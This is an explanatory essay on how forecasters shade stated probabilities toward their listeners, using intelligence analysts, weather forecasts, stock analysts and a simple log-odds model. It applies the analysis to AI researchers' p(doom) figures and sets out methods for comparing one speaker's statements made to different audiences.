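Intelligence analysts answer to people with power over their careers. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, covering about six years from March 2005. In internal versions of their reports, analysts attached numbers to their forecasts, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened.

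The forecasts were very good, and the analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of them. The average Brier score was 0.074, on the 0-to-1 scale of the worked example, and calibration error was 0.016. Discrimination was 0.182 and uncertainty was 0.240, so the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes. The best of the political experts Tetlock studied for a 2005 book accounted for about 20%.

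The little miscalibration in the forecasts came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts with a formula equivalent to multiplying each one's log-odds by a constant. A constant of 2.2 fit the outcomes best, turning 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. The analysts' log-odds were therefore typically less than half as large as their knowledge justified.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution may come from accountability to "multiple, skeptical audiences". Analysts have to defend their assessments to managers and, together with the managers, to senior officials, and mistakes on important questions have the worst consequences for them. Consistent with this, median underconfidence was 10.6 percentage points on harder forecasts and 4.4 on easier ones, and 7.1 on more important forecasts and 4.4 on less important ones. Normally people are overconfident on hard questions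 and underconfident on easy ones. In Policy Options magazine, the researchers attributed the reversal to pressure on analysts to get the harder and more important calls right.

However, the study had no group of unaccountable analysts, so other explanations are possible. The Canadian analysts were more accountable than Tetlock's overconfident experts, but their questions were also easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a reply to the study, point out that Tetlock's experts often forecast five or more years ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts were for less than a year ahead. More than half of the Canadian forecasts earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01.

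Tetlock and Mellers also object that the coders rated difficulty after the fact, so hindsight might have affected their ratings. Hindsight alone would probably not produce the pattern, because coders who saw a surprising outcome would tend to call the question hard, and surprises make forecasters look overconfident. It would be a bigger problem if the coders took a hedged forecast as a sign that the question was hard. A 90% forecast can be underconfident by at most 10 points, while a 60% forecast can be underconfident by up to 40. The "harder" forecasts would then look more underconfident even if accountability had no effect.

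The officials who received the finished reports never saw the numbers, so they could hardly have objected to a 75% that should have been 90%. They did see the accompanying words, though, and analysts may have chosen a cautious phrase first and then a number to match. Managers did see the numbers, so if analysts were adjusting their forecasts for an audience, it was more likely managers. But managers and colleagues also helped produce the forecasts. When several people each have only part of the relevant information, a compromise between their probabilities tends to be closer to 50% than their combined information warrants, even if no one fears criticism.

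Underconfidence also appears in intelligence analysts' answers to experimental tasks, as Mandel and Tetlock note in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). No official will question those answers, which suggests that the underconfidence is a professional habit. Years of accountability could have formed that habit, but so could training that warns analysts about overconfidence and rarely mentions underconfidence.

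The analysts gave very few forecasts between 40% and 60%, though they would have given many if they had only wanted to protect themselves. Mandel and Barnes conclude that analysts try to be informative while avoiding overstatement. But analysts could also protect themselves with vague wording. About 16% of the forecasts that could have had numbers used words such as "could" or "might" instead, and about a fifth of the numbered ones were too vague to judge clearly whether the event had happened. Accountability is a reasonable explanation for some of the caution, but the study can't show how much.

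Even if the explanation is right, it describes a different effect from moving toward an audience's view. An official who doubts every confident claim leads forecasters to state lower probabilities than they believe for likely events and higher ones for unlikely events. If an expert with a credence of 1% hedged as much as the Canadian analysts did, she would say 11%. Nobody has shown that AI researchers hedge in this way, but a high p(doom) could in principle come from caution, and listeners would probably mistake it for alarm.

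### Blame for the last mistake

Critics of intelligence agencies usually focus on a particular error. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they accused American agencies of missing a threat, and after the invasion of Iraq, of seeing weapons that did not exist. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call this alternation "accountability ping-pong". They argue that an agency blamed for missing a threat will start issuing warnings on weaker evidence. It then raises more false alarms, gets a reputation for crying wolf and demands stronger evidence again, until it misses another threat.

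Tetlock and Mellers explain the cycle with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before giving a warning. For example, an agency might look for signs of instability that are on average one standard deviation stronger in unstable governments than in stable ones. If the evidence follows a bell curve in both groups and the agency sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, it will warn about 69% of unstable governments and 31% of stable ones. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises these figures to 84% and 50%. The agency then catches more unstable governments, which may satisfy its critics, but it is no better at telling them from stable ones.

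Accountability can shift a forecaster's probabilities without changing their order. A forecaster who has been criticised for missing a threat can add the same amount to the log-odds of every danger she assesses. Her discrimination stays the same, and her calibration improves only if her earlier figures were too low.

This argument rests on well-known cases, not on measurement. Tetlock and Mellers call the accuracy curves in their paper speculative and say that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are. The Canadian data are also inconclusive. The average forecast differed from the overall frequency of events by less than one percentage point, which might suggest that the analysts had no bias toward warning or reassurance. But some forecasts gave the probability that a threat would occur and others the probability that one would not, so a habit of exaggerating danger could have raised the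 first kind and lowered the second, and cancelled out in the average.

Of the work on forecasting accountability discussed so far, Tetlock and Mellers's 2011 argument comes closest to describing an audience with a known view. An agency under attack knows which error its critics are angry about, and Tetlock and Mellers say that such pressure encourages analysts to tell policymakers what they want to hear. They also suspect that it makes agencies vague, because a claim that something "may" happen can never be wrong.

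People's values can also influence the probabilities they state. The Brier score treats too high and too low a probability as equally bad, but people who have to live with the results usually don't. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in their 2014 reply that analysts whose only error was to miss World War III should not expect public acclaim. Someone who believes that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction may consider that chance intolerable and say 10% to get a response. The 2011 paper recommends keeping the estimate of a risk separate from the judgment of whether it is acceptable. If leaders think that even a 1% chance of an attack is unacceptable, they should make that case to the public and not press analysts for a higher estimate. Similarly, an AI expert could give the 2% estimate and argue that the risk is far too high.

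### What needs an outcome

Outcome accountability in the tournament worked through accuracy scores, which forecasters received about three times a month on average, and its advantage grew as the results came in. Extinction forecasts have no equivalent of outcome accountability or of the accuracy half of the hybrid score. Chang and colleagues consider their results most relevant to forecasts with horizons of 12 to 24 months.

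Even process accountability depended on past outcomes in the tournament. The researchers chose to reward behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in the previous three years, and their guidelines had already improved forecasts in earlier experiments. Nobody has a comparable record for learning how to reason well about human extinction. Reviewers can check an argument for errors and omissions, but when they rate its overall quality, they may mostly be rating how persuasive it is or how closely it matches their own views.

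Tetlock and Kim's result is more likely to carry over to forecasts of AI risk. The researchers needed the real questionnaire answers to measure accuracy, but participants who expected to justify themselves improved without first building up a record of successes and failures. An expert who knew, before forming a view on AI risk, that she would be questioned about it might likewise consider more of the evidence. Unlike an expert judging AI risk, though, the participants had plenty of relevant experience to think harder about, because they had spent their lives observing other people.

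Some AI questions close within a year or two, and an expert could build a record on those. Good calibration there would be a reason to trust her general habits with probabilities, but a weaker reason to trust her p(doom), because people often misjudge timing and near misses. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a forecaster who gave a high probability to a war that did not break out can reply that it almost happened, or that critics should wait a little longer, and that she may be right.

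## How far a forecaster shades a figure toward its listeners

We can't tell from the 1989 experiment how far a speaker would move a probability toward her listeners. But a simple model with assumed numbers can illustrate how moderate shading would change a figure such as 30%, and what a listener would need to know to correct for it.

### A formula for shading

Let *c* be the speaker's credence, *a* the probability her audience favours and *r* the figure she states, all in log-odds. She dislikes misstating her own view, and she also dislikes disagreeing with her audience. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, she chooses the *r* that minimises

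(r − c)² + λ(r − a)².

The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when (r − c) + λ(r − a) = 0. Solving for *r* gives

r = (c + λa)/(1 + λ).

Her stated figure is therefore a weighted average of her credence and the audience's view. The weights depend on λ (lambda), which measures how much disagreeing with the audience bothers her compared with misstating her own view. If λ is 0, she states her credence, and if λ is 1, she states the midpoint between her credence and the audience's view. If λ is 0.25, her credence gets four-fifths of the weight and the audience's view one-fifth.

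A credence of 30% is −0.85 in log-odds, and 1% is −4.60. With λ = 0.25, a researcher at 30% who faces a committee at 1% states a figure of −1.60 in log-odds, or about 17%. If she faces colleagues at 50%, whose log-odds are 0, she says about 34%. Other values of λ give these figures:

| λ | Stated to an audience at 1% | Stated to an audience at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 34% |
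| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 46% |

She moves much further for the committee because it is more than four times as far from her in log-odds as her colleagues are.

A forecaster's λ can vary between occasions. It should be higher when the audience controls her funding, and lower when someone will score her forecast, since a proper scoring rule adds a penalty for departing from her credence. It may also fall once she has committed herself in public, since participants in the 1989 study who had already given their ratings hardly moved.

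The formula holds the forecaster's credence, *c*, fixed, so it covers shading but not changes in her thinking, which would alter *c*. It also fails at the extremes. If an audience considers catastrophe impossible, its log-odds are negative infinity, and the formula predicts that she will agree completely. A real speaker would probably give up on pleasing such people.

### Unknown and mixed audiences

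A speaker who doesn't know her audience's view can only minimise her expected loss. If losses are squared, she uses the same formula but replaces *a* with the average of her guesses about that view. If that average matches her own view, she does not shade at all. This fits the small effect that an unknown audience had on the 1989 ratings, but the model does not account for the more complex thinking that the same audience produced.

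The same applies to a mixed audience. If half the listeners put the probability at 1% and half at 50%, their average log-odds correspond to about 9%, and the researcher says 24%. If she cares three times as much about the listeners at 50%, who may be her colleagues, she says 29%.

Disagreement among the listeners also adds a penalty that the forecaster cannot avoid by choosing a different number. Her smallest possible total penalty is 0.42 when the audience unanimously favours 9% and 1.74 when it is divided, although she states the same figure to both audiences. Declining to give a number, or giving a vague one, is therefore more tempting when the listeners disagree.

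### When listeners can undo the shading

A listener who knows λ and *a* can rearrange the formula to recover the credence:

c = r + λ(r − a).

The committee hears 17%, works backwards and concludes that the researcher believes 30%. Braghieri (2021) points out in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* that people do something like this with letters of recommendation. Readers expect such letters to be warm, so they can take mild praise as a bad sign.

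This correction can hurt an honest speaker. If the committee assumes that everyone shades with λ = 0.25, it will take her honest 30% to mean 52%. She may then have to shade her figure just to be understood, even if she doesn't want to please anyone.

The correction fails when listeners don't know how much a particular speaker shades. If a speaker says 17% to an audience that believes 1%, she could be honest and believe 17%, or she could believe 30% with λ = 0.25 or 80% with λ = 1. Braghieri reaches the same conclusion with a formal model in which a speaker weighs the downside of misrepresenting her view against the esteem she gains by it. A sophisticated audience may be able to recover everything speakers believe if the speakers care equally about esteem, but if they differ enough in how much they care, some information is lost whenever anyone misreports.

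Listeners can also misjudge what the speaker thought they believed. If the committee's estimate is actually 5% and it assumes she knew that, it will adjust her stated 17% to 22%.

### Reputation as a reason to misreport

So far we have assumed that the speaker dislikes disagreement for its own sake. Economists have shown that she may misreport even if she cares only about being useful, because a bad reputation would keep her from influencing later decisions.

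*Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants and so would normally tell the truth. But the decision-maker suspects that some advisers are biased toward one option. An honest adviser whose evidence favours that option may recommend against it to avoid looking biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. The same could happen to an AI researcher testifying to legislators who suspect that some experts exaggerate. If every honest researcher gives a low figure to be heard next time, the legislators learn nothing from a low figure.

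Listeners may also judge a speaker's competence by whether she agrees with them, which can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. He believes that half of experts are always right and the other half guess "safe" or "dangerous" with even odds. By Bayes' rule, an expert who says "safe" has a 64% chance of being one who is always right, while an expert who says "dangerous" has only a 17% chance. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this kind of inference in a 2006 model of media bias, in which news outlets try to seem reliable by slanting their reports toward what customers already believe.

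In their model, bias is less severe when customers get independent evidence of the truth. The example shows why. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, the listener will know that the expert who said "safe" was guessing, and his confidence in the other expert will rise to 67%. An extinction forecaster who disagrees with her audience can't expect any outcome to raise their confidence in her this way.

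Forecasters who are rewarded for seeming well informed may shade even figures that people can check. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this problem in 2006. Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, but a forecaster's own data indicate 6%. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 4%. Clients who hear 4% and take it as honest will infer that her data indicated 6%. If inflation turns out to be 4%, her data will look two points off. If she forecasts 3%, they will infer that her data indicated 4%, which would look exactly right. She therefore does best to move her forecast toward what everyone already expected. Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value, and the forecasts will become less precise instead.

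Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins. Forecasters in such a contest exaggerate their differences from one another, because anyone who wins with a common forecast has to share the prize. Public debate about AI has some of both incentives, since an expert may want colleagues to think her sound and journalists to notice her.

### Opinions stated in public and in private

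Braghieri tested whether people misreport their views in an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students rated their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues, from 0 to 10. Braghieri randomly assigned them to a private condition, where they were promised anonymity, or a public condition, where they received no such promise and were given hints that other participants might see their answers together with their names.

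Public answers were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students considered more socially acceptable on campus. Random assignment makes differences in private opinion an unlikely explanation. But like the 1989 experiment, this one does not fully separate shading from sincere rethinking.

Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, which fits the formula if the campus norm was liberal. The gap between the two groups' average answers was 1.5 times as large in private as in public. In the formula, if two groups face the same audience with the same λ, the gap between their real views is 1 + λ times the gap between their stated views. Braghieri's result would then correspond to a λ of about 0.5, twice the value in the example, and a researcher who believed 30% would tell the committee 11%. This conversion is very rough because the students were rating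 opinions, not probabilities, and liberals and conservatives may have cared about their classmates' approval to different degrees.

Braghieri also measured how much information the answers contained by checking how well they predicted students' characteristics and their choices when money was at stake. For example, Braghieri's plan for a later version of the experiment had students decide how much of a possible $100 prize to share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for LGBTQ inclusion in sport, before learning whether their answers would be private. *Political opinions under pressure*, Orlando's summary of the published research, reports that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. If everyone had shifted their answers by the same amount, a listener could have corrected for the shift without losing any information.

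Braghieri tested whether other students could make that correction by showing them the public answers and paying them for accurate guesses of the private ones. They were fairly good at predicting the average difference but poor at predicting who shifted most. Most did not identify political ideology as the main factor, and many wrongly expected larger shifts among white students and men. They also greatly overestimated how strongly agreement with certain statements indicated a speaker's politics. Listeners to an AI expert may similarly know that experts in general shade their figures for legislators without knowing how much this one does.

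### Speaking to persuade

Some speakers care less about agreeing with an audience than about changing its mind. A small addition to the model shows why they might shade in the opposite direction. Suppose listeners move a fraction *k* of the way from their own view to whatever figure they hear, so that they end up at b = a + k(r − a). The speaker wants them to end up at her own credence, and μ (mu) is how much she cares about this compared with stating her credence. She minimises

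(r − c)² + μ(b − c)²,

and the best figure for her to state is

r = c + [μk(1 − k)/(1 + μk²)](c − a).

If listeners move only part of the way, the term in square brackets is positive, and she states a figure further from the audience than her credence is. She is like a seller who asks for more than she expects to get. With μ = 1 and k = 0.5, the term is 0.2, so she overshoots by as much as the conforming speaker with λ = 0.25 gives way:

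| Audience's view | Credence | Stated by a conformer | Stated by a persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 17% | 48% |
| 50% | 30% | 34% | 27% |

The committee moves to about 9% after hearing 48%. It would have moved only to 6% after hearing an honest 30%.

The motives to conform and to persuade therefore shift the figure in opposite directions, so an observer who knows the audience's view could in principle tell them apart. But in someone with both motives, the shifts might cancel out, and she would say 30% to everyone. The test also assumes that listeners move the same fraction of the way toward a stated figure however extreme it is. If the committee would dismiss 48% as hysterical but take 17% seriously, a speaker who wants to persuade it should say 17%, which would look like conformity.

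A speaker may also want action more than agreement. If she wants every audience to take precautions, she may give them all a high figure, even people who already think the risk is higher than she does. Comparing her statements to different audiences would not reveal this.

### The chance of rain

The Weather Channel, an American television network and website, gives probabilities of rain or snow that anyone can check. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded its forecasts for 42 places from November 2004 to January 2006 and compared them with measurements from nearby weather stations. For forecasts made on the same day, they found:

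| Same-day forecasts | Stated probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts (average) | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| April to September (average) | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| October to March (average) | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Forecasts of 20% | 20% | 5.5% |

The last row comes from 4,930 forecasts, so bad luck can't explain it.

The statistician Nate Silver blamed the audience for forecasts that overstate the chance of rain, in a 2012 magazine article that Curry (2012) quotes at length in *The weatherman is not a moron*. He wrote that people hardly mind when a forecaster predicts rain and the day turns out fine, but are angry when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

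If Rose is right, viewers minded one error less than the other, and the forecaster made that error more often. Curry calls this a precautionary bias. It differs from the shading in the formula because viewers did not already believe that rain was likely.

The Brier score can show how strongly forecasters would have to prefer false alarms to missed rain. If missed rain counts *w* times as much as a false alarm in the score, the best forecast has *w* times the true odds. Stating a 5.5% chance as 20% requires a *w* of about 4.3. But if the same preference applied to every forecast, rain should have followed forecasts of 40% only about 13% of the time. Bickel and Kim instead found that same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. The audience could still be responsible if viewers consider 40% enough warning, so that forecasters need to raise only the low figures.

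Bickel and Kim suspected that the channel's software caused the error. Human forecasters adjusted the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent. Rose himself had explained the forecasting process to them. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company has little reason to fix an error its viewers don't mind.

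The channel also avoided saying 50%. Bickel and Kim counted 4,082 eight-day-ahead forecasts of 60% and only 95 of 50%. *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) quotes Silver's explanation that 50% might seem wishy-washy to consumers. However, human forecasters rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so if the channel avoided 50% because of its audience, someone must have built that into the computer system.

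Later figures show much less bias. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 4.5 million of the channel's forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and found them about one percentage point too low on average. In tables for the American Southeast and Northeast, it rained about 17% of the time when the forecast was 20%. The data exclude same-day forecasts, so they don't show whether the largest error had disappeared.

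Bickel and colleagues compared The Weather Channel's forecasts with those of the National Weather Service, a government agency that doesn't depend on viewers for its income. From October to March, the agency's next-day forecasts gave an average 20.1% chance of rain, and it rained 21.8% of the time. The channel's averaged 24.8%, and it rained 21.6% of the time. We would expect this difference if commercial pressure raises the channel's figures. However, the agency's website did not display 0% and seldom displayed 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%, which probably lowered the agency's average.

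In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. The agency's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. The forecasters may have sincerely believed the 49-foot estimate, but they left out the probability that residents most needed. They later told researchers that they had feared losing the public's confidence. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes.

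In the Grand Forks case, the evidence of audience influence is what the forecasters said. For The Weather Channel, it is Rose's remark. The rain records show only that the channel's figures were too high, and an honest forecaster with bad software would have produced the same errors.

### Stock analysts and their two audiences

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast a company's earnings and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell its shares. Their recommendations have long been too favourable on average. An analyst may be trying to please the company or to encourage small investors to buy, but she may also sincerely think too well of the companies she follows.

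Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts to distinguish sincere over-optimism from shading toward small investors. Small investors tend to follow recommendations, while large institutions pay more attention to earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be optimistic in both, whereas one who is shading for small investors can recommend the shares warmly and still give the institutions a sober forecast. They found that this second pattern was common and that it was related to signs that analysts' incentives conflicted with investors' interests.

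Comparing two statements by the same analyst about the same company, sometimes made on the same day, rules out many other explanations, because she has the same temperament and much the same information in both. But a stock recommendation and an earnings forecast address different questions, since a company with poor earnings can be worth buying if its shares are cheap enough. Companies also like to beat earnings forecasts, so an analyst might lower hers to please management rather than to inform institutions, which would still be shading, but for a different audience.

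In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released e-mails in which analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch disparaged internet stocks that the bank was publicly recommending. The following year, ten firms agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion with American regulators over conflicts of interest in their research. The e-mails are stronger evidence of misreporting than a statistical pattern, because we can compare them with the bank's public recommendations of the same stocks at about the same time. But investigators chose which e-mails to publish, so we can't infer from them how common the practice was. Analysts may also adjust their e-mails to their audience, and sound more cynical to a colleague than they really are.

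*Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) studies analysts in China who recommended a stock to the public while giving fund managers more accurate information in private. The managers sometimes sold the stock that the analyst was publicly recommending. They were also more likely to vote for such analysts in a "star analyst" competition. The private advice was valuable partly because the public advice was poor.

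The magazine that ran the competition later suspended the vote, which created something close to an experiment. According to *Star Analysts' Voting in Emerging Market*, analysts' earnings forecasts then became less optimistic and more accurate. The change was larger among analysts at small brokerages and those with less experience as stars, who presumably had more to gain from votes. This is better evidence of audience influence than the optimism alone, because the analysts' reward changed while their job stayed much the same. Some other change at the same time could have caused the shift, but it would also have to explain why these analysts responded most.

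Scoring discourages forecasters from shading their figures only if the people who reward them care about the score. Earnings forecasts are scored every time a company reports its results, yet analysts still shaded them. Xing and Li (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who gave a company a high recommendation but a low earnings forecast were less accurate about that company, but were more likely to keep their position at the same firm or avoid a move to a smaller one.

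### Estimating the shading without an outcome

Nobody will be able to check p(doom) figures against an observed frequency, the way Bickel and Kim checked rain forecasts. Leaked messages are rare, and no one has randomly assigned AI experts to speak to hopeful or worried audiences. That leaves Malmendier and Shanthikumar's method of comparing what the same person tells different listeners.

In the shading formula, this comparison is enough to estimate both λ and the credence. If a speaker gives figures r₁ and r₂ to audiences at a₁ and a₂, her credence cancels out of the difference:

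r₁ − r₂ = [λ/(1 + λ)](a₁ − a₂).

The researcher says 17% to a committee at 1% and 34% to colleagues at 50%. Her two figures differ by 0.92 in log-odds, and her audiences' views differ by 4.60. The ratio is 0.2, so λ is 0.25, and the formula then gives a credence of 30%. Moderate errors change this estimate only slightly in this example. If she rounds her figures to 15% and 35%, the estimate is 31%. If she thought the committee was at 5%, it is 28%.

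The calculation depends much more heavily on the assumption that her credence, her λ and the question were the same both times. Some pair of values for the two unknowns will always fit two statements, so a good fit is no evidence that she shaded. A researcher who believed 17% when she met the committee and 34% by the time she spoke to her colleagues would have given the same two figures without shading either.

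## How to tell a shifted figure from a changed mind or a changed question

If a researcher tells a committee 17% and her colleagues 34%, she may have shifted her figure to suit the audience, changed her mind, or answered a different question. An observer can distinguish the first explanation from the other two only with a within-speaker comparison. This pairs two statements that one person made close together, about the same outcome, time horizon and conditions, to two audiences whose views are obvious or were measured beforehand. If the figures shift toward each audience's views in many such pairs, the audience is the most likely cause.

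A third statement would help. If she goes back to her colleagues soon after the hearing and says 34% again, the 17% probably depended on the committee. If she now tells them 17% too, she has probably changed her mind, perhaps because preparing for the hearing exposed a weak step in her argument.

### One person, several figures

A changed question can easily look like a changed mind, as with the figures attributed to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) lists him at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts him at about 50%. Anyone comparing the two would think he had become far more worried.

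In April 2023 Christiano published a post on his views about "doom", giving different figures for different outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces these figures, in which "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by later AI that those systems build |
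| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

The March figure is close to Christiano's probabilities for takeover and mass death, and "about 50%" is close to the figure in the last row. In log-odds, 15% and 46% are 1.6 apart, but he could have given both at the same time without adjusting either for his audience.

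A person may also give different figures under different conditions. Replying to readers, Christiano said that his 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If nobody ever made an effort, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He also said that "no effort" was hard to define. One reader, whose own figure was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50% and was surprised that they were so close.

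If an interviewer asks only for a "p(doom)", the speaker has to guess what the audience means by it, and may guess differently for different audiences. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which had only 21 respondents, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom, although many published definitions do.

### What to record

For each statement, a researcher should record the following:

| Item | What it helps to rule out |
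|---|---|
| Exact wording of the question and answer | A different outcome, horizon or condition |
| Date | New evidence between the statements |
| Venue and expected audience | A mistake about whom the speaker had in mind |
| Who asked, and whether the speaker volunteered the figure | A number that came from the interviewer |
| Quotation or journalist's paraphrase | A change made in reporting |
| Whether the figure takes account of other people's opinions | A switch between two kinds of estimate |
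| Form of the answer: number, range, words only or refusal | The loss of cases where the speaker avoided a number |

An interviewer can suggest an answer while asking for one. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page accompanying a book on AI risk, quotes an exchange in which an interviewer guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, replied that he would probably give that range too. A list that shows only "Leike: 10–90%" omits the fact that the interviewer gave the range first.

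Reporting can also turn one interview into two apparent positions. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, covered Christiano's appearance on the technology podcast Bankless. The headline figure was his estimate for a takeover in which many or most humans die, but in the same interview he put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at about 50-50. A journalist could honestly have put either number in the headline. Bankless gives its question as "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?", which specifies neither an outcome nor a date.

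A stated probability can also change a lot depending on whether the speaker allows for other people's opinions. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk above 50% on his own reasoning, but at 10–20% after allowing for the views of people who disagree. A researcher who compared the first figure from one venue with the second from another would find a large audience effect that might not exist.

Whoever decides whether two questions match should do so without seeing the answers. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept a loose match when the figures differ in an interesting way and to require a close one when they don't. The researcher should also collect every statement from a fixed period, because anyone who searches only for striking contrasts will find some.

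### What existing lists leave out

Public lists of p(doom) figures are useful for finding statements but can't replace this record. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, links each percentage in its *List of p(doom) values* to a source and warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. But the list shows no dates or venues, and it puts individuals' figures beside survey averages. *The Economics of p(doom)* took its estimates from this list, so these omissions have already reached academic work.

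Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags people who lead or co-founded companies building frontier AI, which is useful because speakers may have their employer in mind as an audience. The page accompanying the book includes quotations, sometimes with the interviewer's question, but everyone it quotes signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk.

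The most careful list is Globaia's *How It Could Go*. It gives the wording, date and citation for each estimate and marks those that the forecaster has revised. It uses different symbols for four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Globaia also removed figures that it could not trace to the forecaster's own words.

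None of the four lists records who was listening. They also tend to give only one current figure per person, whereas a within-speaker comparison needs several figures from the same person.

### Knowing what the audience thought

A venue's name can be a poor guide to its audience's views. At the Harvard event on AI risk described earlier, 93% of the attendees analysed agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% had agreed with the same statement, so a researcher who coded the event's audience as fairly sceptical because it was at Harvard would have been badly wrong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the gap to the fact that undergraduates made up only 4% of those attendees.

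To show whether a talk moved its audience, organisers have to survey the audience before the talk as well as after it. At Harvard, Nate Soares argued that superintelligent AI would threaten human extinction, and by the end the audience's median answer had risen from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Had the organisers asked only afterwards, the audience would have appeared to agree with Soares from the start.

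Audience tuning depends on what the speaker thought her listeners believed, and even a good survey of the listeners measures only their actual beliefs. Ideally, someone would ask the speaker what she thinks they believe before she goes on stage.

### How much of the difference is noise

A speaker's figure may vary even when the question and audience don't. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence, because the numbers express his beliefs imprecisely. He advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. Moving from 50% to 33% or 66% roughly halves or doubles the odds, a change of about 0.7 in log-odds.

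Let σ be the standard deviation of one person's repeated answers, in log-odds. If two answers vary independently, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ². To detect an average audience effect of δ, with one pair of statements from each speaker, a study needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

speakers. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance (its *power*) of detecting an effect that is real. As an illustration, take σ = 0.7 from Christiano's remark and assume an audience effect of 0.5, enough to lower 30% to about 21%. Then

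n = 2 × 0.49 × 7.84/0.25 ≈ 31.

These inputs are guesses, and the required number of speakers is sensitive to them. Halving the audience effect to 0.25 raises it to about 123. If the effect averages 0.5 but varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the study needs about 39 speakers.

We can learn very little from a single pair of figures. With this much noise, two figures from one person must differ by about 1.9 in log-odds before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Someone who told one audience 30%, for example, would have to tell the other less than 6% or more than 75%. The figures from the researcher who said 17% and 34% differ by only 0.92, and two answers to the same audience would differ by at least that much about 35% of the time. When journalists catch an expert giving two different numbers, the difference is usually about this small.

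Christiano's three numbers were only an example of how he might answer, so a real study should measure the noise, for example by also collecting pairs of statements that each speaker made to similar audiences. Some people will be much steadier than Christiano, perhaps because they remember what they said last time. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, complains that the number has come to work socially as a "weird astrological sign". Someone who treats her p(doom) as part of her identity may repeat it everywhere, which reduces the noise but is little evidence of how firmly she believes it.

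The control pairs can also help detect shifts that cancel out in the average. If half the speakers conform to their audiences and the other half exaggerate to persuade them, the average effect may be zero, but figures given to opposing audiences should still differ more widely than figures given to similar ones.

Adding more speakers does not fix a consistent mismatch between the questions that two audiences ask. If legislators always ask about extinction and colleagues always ask about loss of control, even a thousand pairs of answers will not separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests how large the resulting error could be. Its medians for two wordings, 5% and 10%, differ by 0.75 in log-odds, which is more than the audience effect in the example.

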